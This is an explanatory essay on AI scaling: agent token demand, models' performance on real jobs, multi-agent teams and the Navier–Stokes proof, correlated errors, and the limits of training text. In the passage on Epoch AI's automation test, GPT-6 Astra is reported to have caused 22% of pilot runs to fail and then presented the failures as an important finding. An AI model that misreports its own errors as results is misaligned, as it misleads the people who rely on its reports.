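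Token counts exaggerate the growth in demand for hardware, however, because agents keep rereading the same text. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each one. It ends with 100,000 tokens of text, but if every step sends the whole context again, the provider counts 2.55 million tokens of input. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were repeated text, which takes much less arithmetic to process than new text. No one outside the companies knows how large the models processing these tokens are, either.

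There are signs of a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. If the shortage gets worse, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. A company could then copy its model at will but still have to choose which customers get to run it.

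### What one "worker" can do

All these estimates apply only to work that the models can do. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The graders would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes if an employee had handed it in.

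A reviewer could easily miss some of the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Both models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

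The institute repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. The test covers only a handful of tasks from one research institute, and some of them depend on house style.

Results are similar on a wider test, the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out.

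If a model meets 65% of the requirements, someone has to find and fix the rest, so the model is not worth 65% of an employee. Suppose a person takes two hours to check and repair a piece of work that would take them eight hours to do alone. They can then finish four pieces a day instead of one. But 7 million digital workers, each producing one piece a day, would need 1.75 million reviewers, and adding more copies without more reviewers would not increase the amount of finished work.

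The need for review can disappear suddenly once a model is reliable enough at a task. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

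## What can many copies achieve together?

A count of digital workers is most useful if twice as many copies finish twice as much work. Some researchers expect more than that, because the hardware that runs extra copies can also train a better model. But the gain may also be smaller, because copies tend to make the same mistakes, some steps have to wait for others, and much of what a job requires is known only to the people doing it.

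### Why twice the hardware might do four times the work

In *Train once, deploy many* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the optimistic case that a company can justify spending far more on training a model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because it trains the model once and can then run any number of copies. They argue that extra computing power allows the company both to run more copies and to train a better model for all of them.

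Write f(T, I) for the output of an AI system with training compute T and inference compute I. Erdil and Besiroglu assume two things:

1. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
2. More inference can make up for less training. If training compute falls by a factor of x, output stays the same as long as inference compute rises by a factor of x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

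The second assumption holds for any x, including x = T, which gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant,

output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, or 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Output quadruples if c is exactly 1 and rises 2.8-fold if it is 0.5.

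Developers can use more training compute to save on inference by distilling a model or training a small one for longer, or they can do the reverse with long reasoning, search and repeated attempts. Each method has diminishing returns. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, shrinking a model from 74 billion parameters to 30 billion at the same loss takes 55% more training compute and cuts the compute per token by 59%, which corresponds to a c of about 2. Shrinking it further, to 20 billion, multiplies training compute by another 2.2 and cuts the compute per token by only a third, for a c of about 0.5. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach that loss with any amount of text.

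Erdil and Besiroglu accept that training and inference compute can usually be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude, even when several methods are combined. That range is enough for their argument, because a developer who scales both together never needs an extreme ratio between them. The argument eventually fails because every product takes some minimum amount of computation and, for most tasks, a better model eventually stops improving the result. They also assume fixed prices, but if the supply of code quadruples, buyers will probably pay less for each line.

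Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on. Half the chips are used for training and half for making more chips, nothing wears out, and c is 1. Each doubling of the stock of chips takes less time than the last. With their starting values, the first takes 1.05 units of time, the second 0.65 and the third 0.43, and the stock becomes infinite after 3.14 units. Something the model leaves out, such as chips wearing out or the time it takes to build a factory, would have to prevent this. They call several of their assumptions unrealistic, including that output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers.

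### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he worked on with Erdil and Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines how companies would use AI that can do basically anything a person can. He gives himself a 25% chance of being roughly right. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI will be and too little to what a firm could do with software staff.

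Such a firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, with their skills and judgment intact. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every proposed change to the code. A central model could absorb what the copies learned, and the firm could distil cheaper specialists from it for jobs such as running a data centre. The firm could also spend more on computing for roles whose decisions are more valuable, and Patel suggests that spending $100 billion a year on the chief executive might be worthwhile.

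Patel considers evolution the biggest difference. He cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't reproduce until their descendants fill every market, and answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A firm made of software could copy its whole organisation, try variations and keep those that work. Patel still expects markets to survive as an outside check, because a very large firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling executives who know everything about the business.

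Copying and scaling a model would need little beyond today's methods once it was good enough at the job. Merging copies is much more speculative. Averaging their weights can dilute rare lessons and damage existing skills, though Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". A company run by copies of one mind would also repeat that mind's errors in every department.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

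The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents found the proof. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force. This took them about 50 hours.

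Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also switched to a better version of the model when one became available, and used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had this guidance and about 10,000 agents. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and formal checking took another 17 hours.

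The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, and sent about three messages an hour. The agents therefore spent most of their time working alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At GPT-5.5's list price of about $30 per million tokens, the output tokens would cost $3.9 million.

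It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because nobody has published a comparable run with fewer. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours and the Navier–Stokes result up to 880,000, but the model improved between the two and the later agents started from the earlier solution.

A dispute over credit adds to the uncertainty. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already shown, with help from Claude and Codex, that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the two were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort, but denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve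 its models, but it cannot rule this out. If outside information did narrow the search, the number of agents explains less of the success.

### What happens when researchers vary the number

Controlled experiments give a clearer comparison, but on much smaller problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. Every system had the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The number of turns, each an exchange of reasoning and response, grew as the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling a team multiplied its turns by about 3.3.

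A single agent took about 7 turns, a team without a leader 26, and a team with both a leader and direct contact between members 44. The budget therefore averaged about 670 tokens a turn for the single agent, 180 for the leaderless team and 110 for the team with a leader. With more than three or four agents, each had too few tokens left to reason properly.

The effect of teamwork also depended on the task. A team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where members can examine different figures at the same time. But every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before.

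These results are a good guide to whether a developer should split a small budget among several agents, but they are less useful for judging what a company with hardware to spare should do. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so messaging one another used little of their budget.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. It cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed, and lists three suspected causes: redundant work, too little variety and growing coordination overhead. Few studies have measured team size, coordination and results together in software development.

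Results can also get worse without any trouble in communication. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that voting alone can raise a score at first and then lower it, if a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, so that each copy gets them right 85% of the time, and half are hard, with a success rate of 40%. If the copies' errors are independent, the majority's overall score is:

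| Copies voting | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% |
| 11 | 62.2% |
| 101 | 51% |

With three copies, the group gains more on easy questions than it loses on hard ones. With 101 copies, it gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's latest figures, from November, on how its own researchers use agents. Between March and October, the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may account for part of the improvement.

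OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose roughly fortyfold, from about $14 in late March to more than $600 in mid-August. By then, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked, so their running time more than tripled over the summer. Some commentators have concluded from these figures that forty times the spending bought only three times the work. The report gives no such ratio, and the 3.1 compares agents' running time with people's working time in mid-August, not with agents' own running time in March.

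By October, the median researcher was spending $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure, while average running time had risen only to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. An hour of agent time may therefore have cost about twice as much as in August, though this estimate is very rough because it compares a median with an average. More expensive models or agents that write more text per hour could explain the increase.

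Running time also includes time spent on work that fails. In the six months covered by the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

The researchers value the agents highly but don't trust their judgment. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The Rundown AI reports that researchers complained of "AI slop" in interviews and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said Codex had helped produce important insights for the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

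### Copies share blind spots

A thousand copies can be much less informative than a thousand independent experts. Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity, each with a random error of variance σ², and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

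As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² remains. The average of any number of copies is therefore no more precise than the average of 1/ρ independent estimates:

| Correlation between copies | 10 copies are worth | 10,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 independent copies | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Even different models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, random mistakes would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes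 become more alike as they become more capable. These figures measure agreement between different models, so we can't simply use them as ρ in the formula, but copies of one model probably share even more mistakes.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero averaged 71% on single attempts at the AIME 2024 exam. When the most common of 64 answers to each problem counted, it scored 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. If each attempt at every problem had an independent 71% chance of success, voting would almost never fail. On the four problems it missed, some wrong answer came up at least as often as the right one, and more attempts would not have fixed that.

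When a program can check the answers, one success among thousands of attempts is enough, and the copies don't have to vote. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested a model on a set of real software faults, using software tests to identify successful fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. Without an automatic check, methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts. OpenAI also asked its Navier–Stokes groups to try different approaches, which makes their attempts less correlated but helps only if at least one copy can think of an approach that works.

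### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law applies to copies that share a job, as it does to processors. The steps that have to happen in order limit how much faster the job can get. For example, a research project might take 100 days, with 50 spent writing code, 30 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to do next. If agents cut the coding to one day, the project still takes 51 days, and thousands more agents could save at most one more day.

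OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to limit progress. It also says computing power may become a more important constraint as others ease. Agents can write code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the experiments still have to share the available chips.

Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up one job of fixed size. The copies can still take on more jobs, as when OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. Better models may also shorten the part of a job that must be done in sequence, for example by choosing better experiments so that a project needs fewer.

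Evidence from Anthropic suggests that these limits have not yet stopped progress from speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

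The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even a true doubling would be consistent with Amdahl's law, since a process runs twice as fast when half of its sequential work takes no time. The limit would become visible only if progress stopped speeding up while companies kept adding agents.

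### Local knowledge and slow institutions

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners cannot collect much of the knowledge an economy depends on. This knowledge consists of temporary, local details, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who have it may never write it down. Hayek concluded that those people should make most of the decisions, with prices coordinating them. The same problem applies to copies of a model. Ten thousand copies may contain everything in the textbooks about a factory's machines but not the fact that one machine jams on damp mornings, and adding more copies won't supply it.

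Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig write in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this argument because it can turn local, unspoken knowledge into a form that others can use and can process far more information in one place. Both abilities would favour more central control and larger firms, much as Patel expects. But someone still has to let the system observe the work, and employees whose pay depends on what only they know have little reason to help. What the system records may also soon be out of date.

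Organisations also take time to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change. Electric power followed that pattern. In 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

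A new firm staffed by AI might avoid some of this delay because it would have no old routines to unlearn. The rapid rise in spending at OpenAI shows that adoption can be fast when users build the tools themselves and don't need anyone else's permission. Few other workplaces meet those conditions. A hospital, for example, has to satisfy regulators, insurers, doctors and patients before it can let agents prescribe drugs.

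Institutions can move faster when they have a strong enough reason. In 2020, developers of Covid-19 vaccines overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived, so the first vaccines were in use within a year. Researchers still had to wait for enough trial volunteers to catch the disease, and adding more researchers, human or artificial, could not have shortened the wait.

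## Will the supply of human text limit training?

By the refitted scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should train on about three times as much text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. They estimated that the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, grows by between zero and 10% a year. If both trends continue, developers will eventually use up the supply of new human text.

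### How much text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, started from the size of Google's index. They estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Each of these numbers is uncertain. The number of pages, for example, could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. When the researchers let all the inputs vary, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

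They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or gibberish, and earlier filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of it without harming a model. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the researchers treated as multiplying the supply by about three to five. The result was roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. About 100 trillion of the 300 trillion are distinct (a fifth of 510 trillion), and the rest are repeats.

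Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 85,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Developers who train smaller models for longer would exhaust the stock sooner, by 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the scaling law recommends.

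The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that such text was roughly half web pages and half curated collections such as books and scientific papers, for a total of only about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, and that repeating text does less harm than expected.

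### What has happened since

Llama 3, released in April 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Open models kept up with the forecast growth rate for a year and then fell behind:

| Year | 15 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year | Example of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 trillion | Llama 3: 15 trillion |
| 2025 | 36 trillion | Qwen3: 36 trillion |
| 2026 | 86 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 trillion |

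*DeepSeek-V4* reports a training set of 33 trillion tokens. If growth resumed at the old rate from that size, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028, which still fits the forecast. The largest closed models may already use far more text, but their developers don't publish exact totals.

Much recent training text also comes from language models rather than people. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens. Other language models wrote about 10 trillion of those tokens. The remaining 12 trillion or so are fewer than Llama 3 was trained on two years earlier.

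The same project shows how much filtering reduces the supply of web text. Its developers drew on three large web crawls, one of them Common Crawl, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 130 trillion tokens. After selecting by language, cleaning the pages and removing duplicates, they had 6.75 trillion tokens of web text, of which less than one trillion scored in the top quality tier. This suggests that developers run short of the text they most want long before they run out of text altogether. It doesn't disprove the estimate of 100 trillion usable tokens, because the project's stricter choices about language and quality account for part of the difference.

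### Text that is hard to get

Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that, within about a year, website owners had told crawlers not to collect roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection. The share was at least 28% among C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Developers can keep the copies they already have, so these restrictions mainly affect new text.

Private text is more plentiful than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps together hold about the same. Using all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and the text is divided among rival companies.

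The researchers concluded that images and video could not prevent a shortage, although they estimate that the stock of video is large. At 30 tokens per second, it comes to 1,350 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 million years of footage. Transcripts of the speech would add much less. If someone talked through every second at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 150 trillion tokens, and most footage has far less talking than that.

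Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts for small amounts of specialised text makes more sense.

### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four passes over the same data worked nearly as well as training on an equal number of fresh tokens. Further passes helped less and less.

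Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on up to 16 passes over web text, and trained others of the same sizes on fresh text only. For each repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss:

value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − distinct tokens) / repeated tokens

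Suppose a model trained twice on a billion tokens reaches the same loss as one trained once on 1.9 billion fresh tokens. The second pass helped as much as 0.9 billion fresh tokens would have, so each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In the experiments, this value ranged from 0.87 to 1.02 for a second pass.

More passes lowered the average value. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after about

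2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter this gives 2.7 × 2.05 ≈ 5.5 passes, and at 300 it gives 2.7 × 3.93 ≈ 10.6. The formula runs slightly high, since the measured values were four to five passes up to a ratio of 20 and about ten at 300.

With 5.5 passes over the text, the 4.5 repeats count for half as much as new text, so the whole run is worth 1 + 4.5/2, or about 3.3 times the distinct text. With 10.6 passes, it is worth 5.8 times the distinct text. The multiplier of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues used therefore looks reasonable.

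It is less clear how to apply the formula to the largest current models, because Chai and Xiong tested only models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21 training tokens per parameter counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, but about 670 counting only the 49 billion that process any one token.

Repeating text also does more harm if a developer keeps enlarging the model after new text has run out. With the same billion tokens, the best number of passes through the text was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four.

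The order of the repeats matters too. Going through the whole collection before starting again worked much better than repeating each portion many times in a row. Some kinds of text also tolerate repetition better than others. Chai and Xiong found that predictable text such as code suffered most from heavy repetition, while books held up well. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that mathematical text tolerated repetition fairly well, but results with Wikipedia text worsened sharply after two passes. A developer with a small, excellent collection therefore can't assume that it can be repeated as many times as ordinary web pages.

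Researchers disagree about the effect of repeating text when the ratio of text to parameters is high. Chai and Xiong found that the disadvantage of repeated text compared with new text shrinks as this ratio rises. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found the opposite and concluded that larger models with plenty of text should make fewer than four passes. They inferred the value of repeated tokens from a curve fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong point out that where such a curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated amount of text. The same kind of inference showed no consistent trend in their own results. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements are more convincing, but both studies used models with at most a few hundred million parameters in these comparisons.

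### Spending more compute on the same text

A model trained on many passes through a small collection of text starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text rises. One remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Weights stay large only if training on the text keeps increasing their size, which makes accidental details of the text harder to memorize.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. The usual training recipe reached a loss of 3.75 at best, and making the model larger or adding passes over the text eventually raised the loss. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual setting, larger models kept improving.

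The researchers then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and a different order of documents. To predict a token, they averaged the models' scores for every candidate. This differs from merging, which combines the models' weights. Each model tends to pick up somewhat different patterns from the same text, and the average can use all of them. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

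| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving at that limit | Data saving in models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Heavier weight decay and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

A fivefold saving means that the usual recipe would need five times as much text to match the result. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The largest saving from an actual group of models was 3.75-fold, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

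Those five models had 7 billion parameters in total and were trained on 200 million tokens of text. If each made 8 to 16 passes, training them took roughly 7 × 10^19 to 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is more than 5,000 times the compute needed to train a model on the same text at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer whose largest run already takes months cannot increase its compute by nearly that much. The method is better suited to scarce specialised text, because the collection is small enough to train many models on it for many passes.

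Kim and colleagues tested such a case by giving a 3-billion-parameter model further training in mathematics. They averaged eight models trained on 4 billion tokens, and the combination scored 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. Less than half of the combination's gain over the standard recipe with 4 billion tokens came from averaging. The rest came from repeating the text and changing the batch size, which the researchers did not do for the 73-billion-token run.

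Users can run a single model instead of the whole group. The researchers had eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained one student model of the same size on a mix of that text and the original text. The student was an eighth the size of the group but kept 83% of its advantage over the best single model. The extra computing is therefore mostly in training.

### Rewriting what people wrote

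A synthetic rewrite presents a document in another form, such as a tutorial, a table or a set of questions and answers. Training on the same facts in different words teaches a model more than another pass over the original. But rewriting takes compute, because a language model has to read each document and write the new version.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included this cost in their calculations. If a share R of the training tokens are rewrites, and the rewriter has M parameters, then

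C ≈ 6ND + 4MRD

The 4M is 2M FLOP to read each token of the original plus 2M to write each token of the new version. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and rewrites making up 32% of the training data, rewriting takes 3.6 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model, but only 1.6% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model.

That difference helps explain why rewrites became more useful as computing budgets grew. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The researchers predicted the 32% figure from smaller runs, then trained four models with the larger budget. The model trained with 32% rewrites had the lowest average loss.

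That model did better than the model that wrote the rewrites on 10 of 16 sources of text, using about a tenth of the training compute. Its average was slightly worse, at 0.983 bits per byte against 0.972, where lower is better. Most of the difference came from computer code, which was scarce in the original web text. Without that source, the two averages are almost identical. A model trained only on the original text averaged 1.061.

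The rewriter in this experiment had learned from 11 trillion tokens, so its rewrites could add knowledge that the originals lacked. Roberts and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They trained a rewriter on only the 5 billion tokens of original text, plus 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model to teach it the task. The rewriter was the same size as the model trained on its output. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best run on the originals alone. On question-answering tests, though, rewrites helped the largest model only when the compute budget exceeded that of six passes over the data.

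Qin and colleagues forecast that paraphrasing would stop helping models with 7 billion parameters or more. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this, but that model had plenty of original text and an outside rewriter. Their test with limited text stopped at 3 billion parameters, so neither result shows whether paraphrasing helps a large model that has run out of original text.

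Better rewriting can increase the benefit. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to train rewriters. They rewarded text that was well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model at its current stage. Whenever the model stopped improving, they updated the rewriters and produced a fresh batch of text. Models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, given a tenth of the text that the scaling law recommends, got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much value from that text as they did from simply repeating it.

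The arrangement of rewrites also matters. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, produced 32 new versions of each document in a 200-million-token collection. A 300-million-parameter model trained on these versions, shuffled together as separate documents, did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much original text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this to 1.64 times. Cutting the original into pieces and inserting reasoning that led from one piece to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The advantage of long documents grew with the amount of generated text. But the 32 rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, more than 18 times the original collection, and the gain was equivalent to less than doubling that collection.

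Developers already use synthetic text on a far larger scale. Much of it in *K2-Horizon* consists of worked answers to mathematics and programming problems, and 1.5 trillion tokens are dialogues based on such answers. According to the report, models generating this much text easily fall into a few repetitive patterns. To prevent this, the developers varied the subject, difficulty and style of each request. They measured variety by how well the text compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. They did not check most of the answers, because they believed that a long solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of useful steps. The finished models perform well for their size, but nobody knows how much human text the synthetic text replaced, because the developers did not train a full-size version without it.

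### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make language models much worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

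When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare words and facts disappear first. If a word makes up one in every thousand words of human writing, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of leaving it out, because 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. A model trained only on a sample without the word cannot learn it, and neither can a model trained only on the first one's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain facts and expressions far rarer than one in a thousand. Each generation of models loses some of these and cannot recover them from its own text.

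The argument assumes that each generation's output replaces the human text, but developers have no reason to discard the human text they have. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing earlier data with keeping it. In a simple statistical model, error grew by the same amount every generation when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded about 1.6 times its first-generation level when new data were added to all the earlier data. Keeping the earlier text also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

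Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The second model had a lower loss than the first, so model output does not always make training worse. One explanation is that the second model combines what it learns from the original text with the somewhat different patterns that the first model found, much as averaging two models does.

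Old human text is easy to keep, but new human text is getting harder to find because models now write so much of the web. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Roberts and colleagues limited the problem by using only web pages collected before 2023. Developers who need text about recent events can't do that, so they have to separate human writing from machine writing or accept a mixture.

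### Do the results apply to the largest models?

Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, about 1/165,000 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. When they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the estimated saving remained above fivefold, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is still about 20,000 times larger. Roberts and colleagues' largest runs come closer to that scale, since each used 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute that the 6ND rule gives for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

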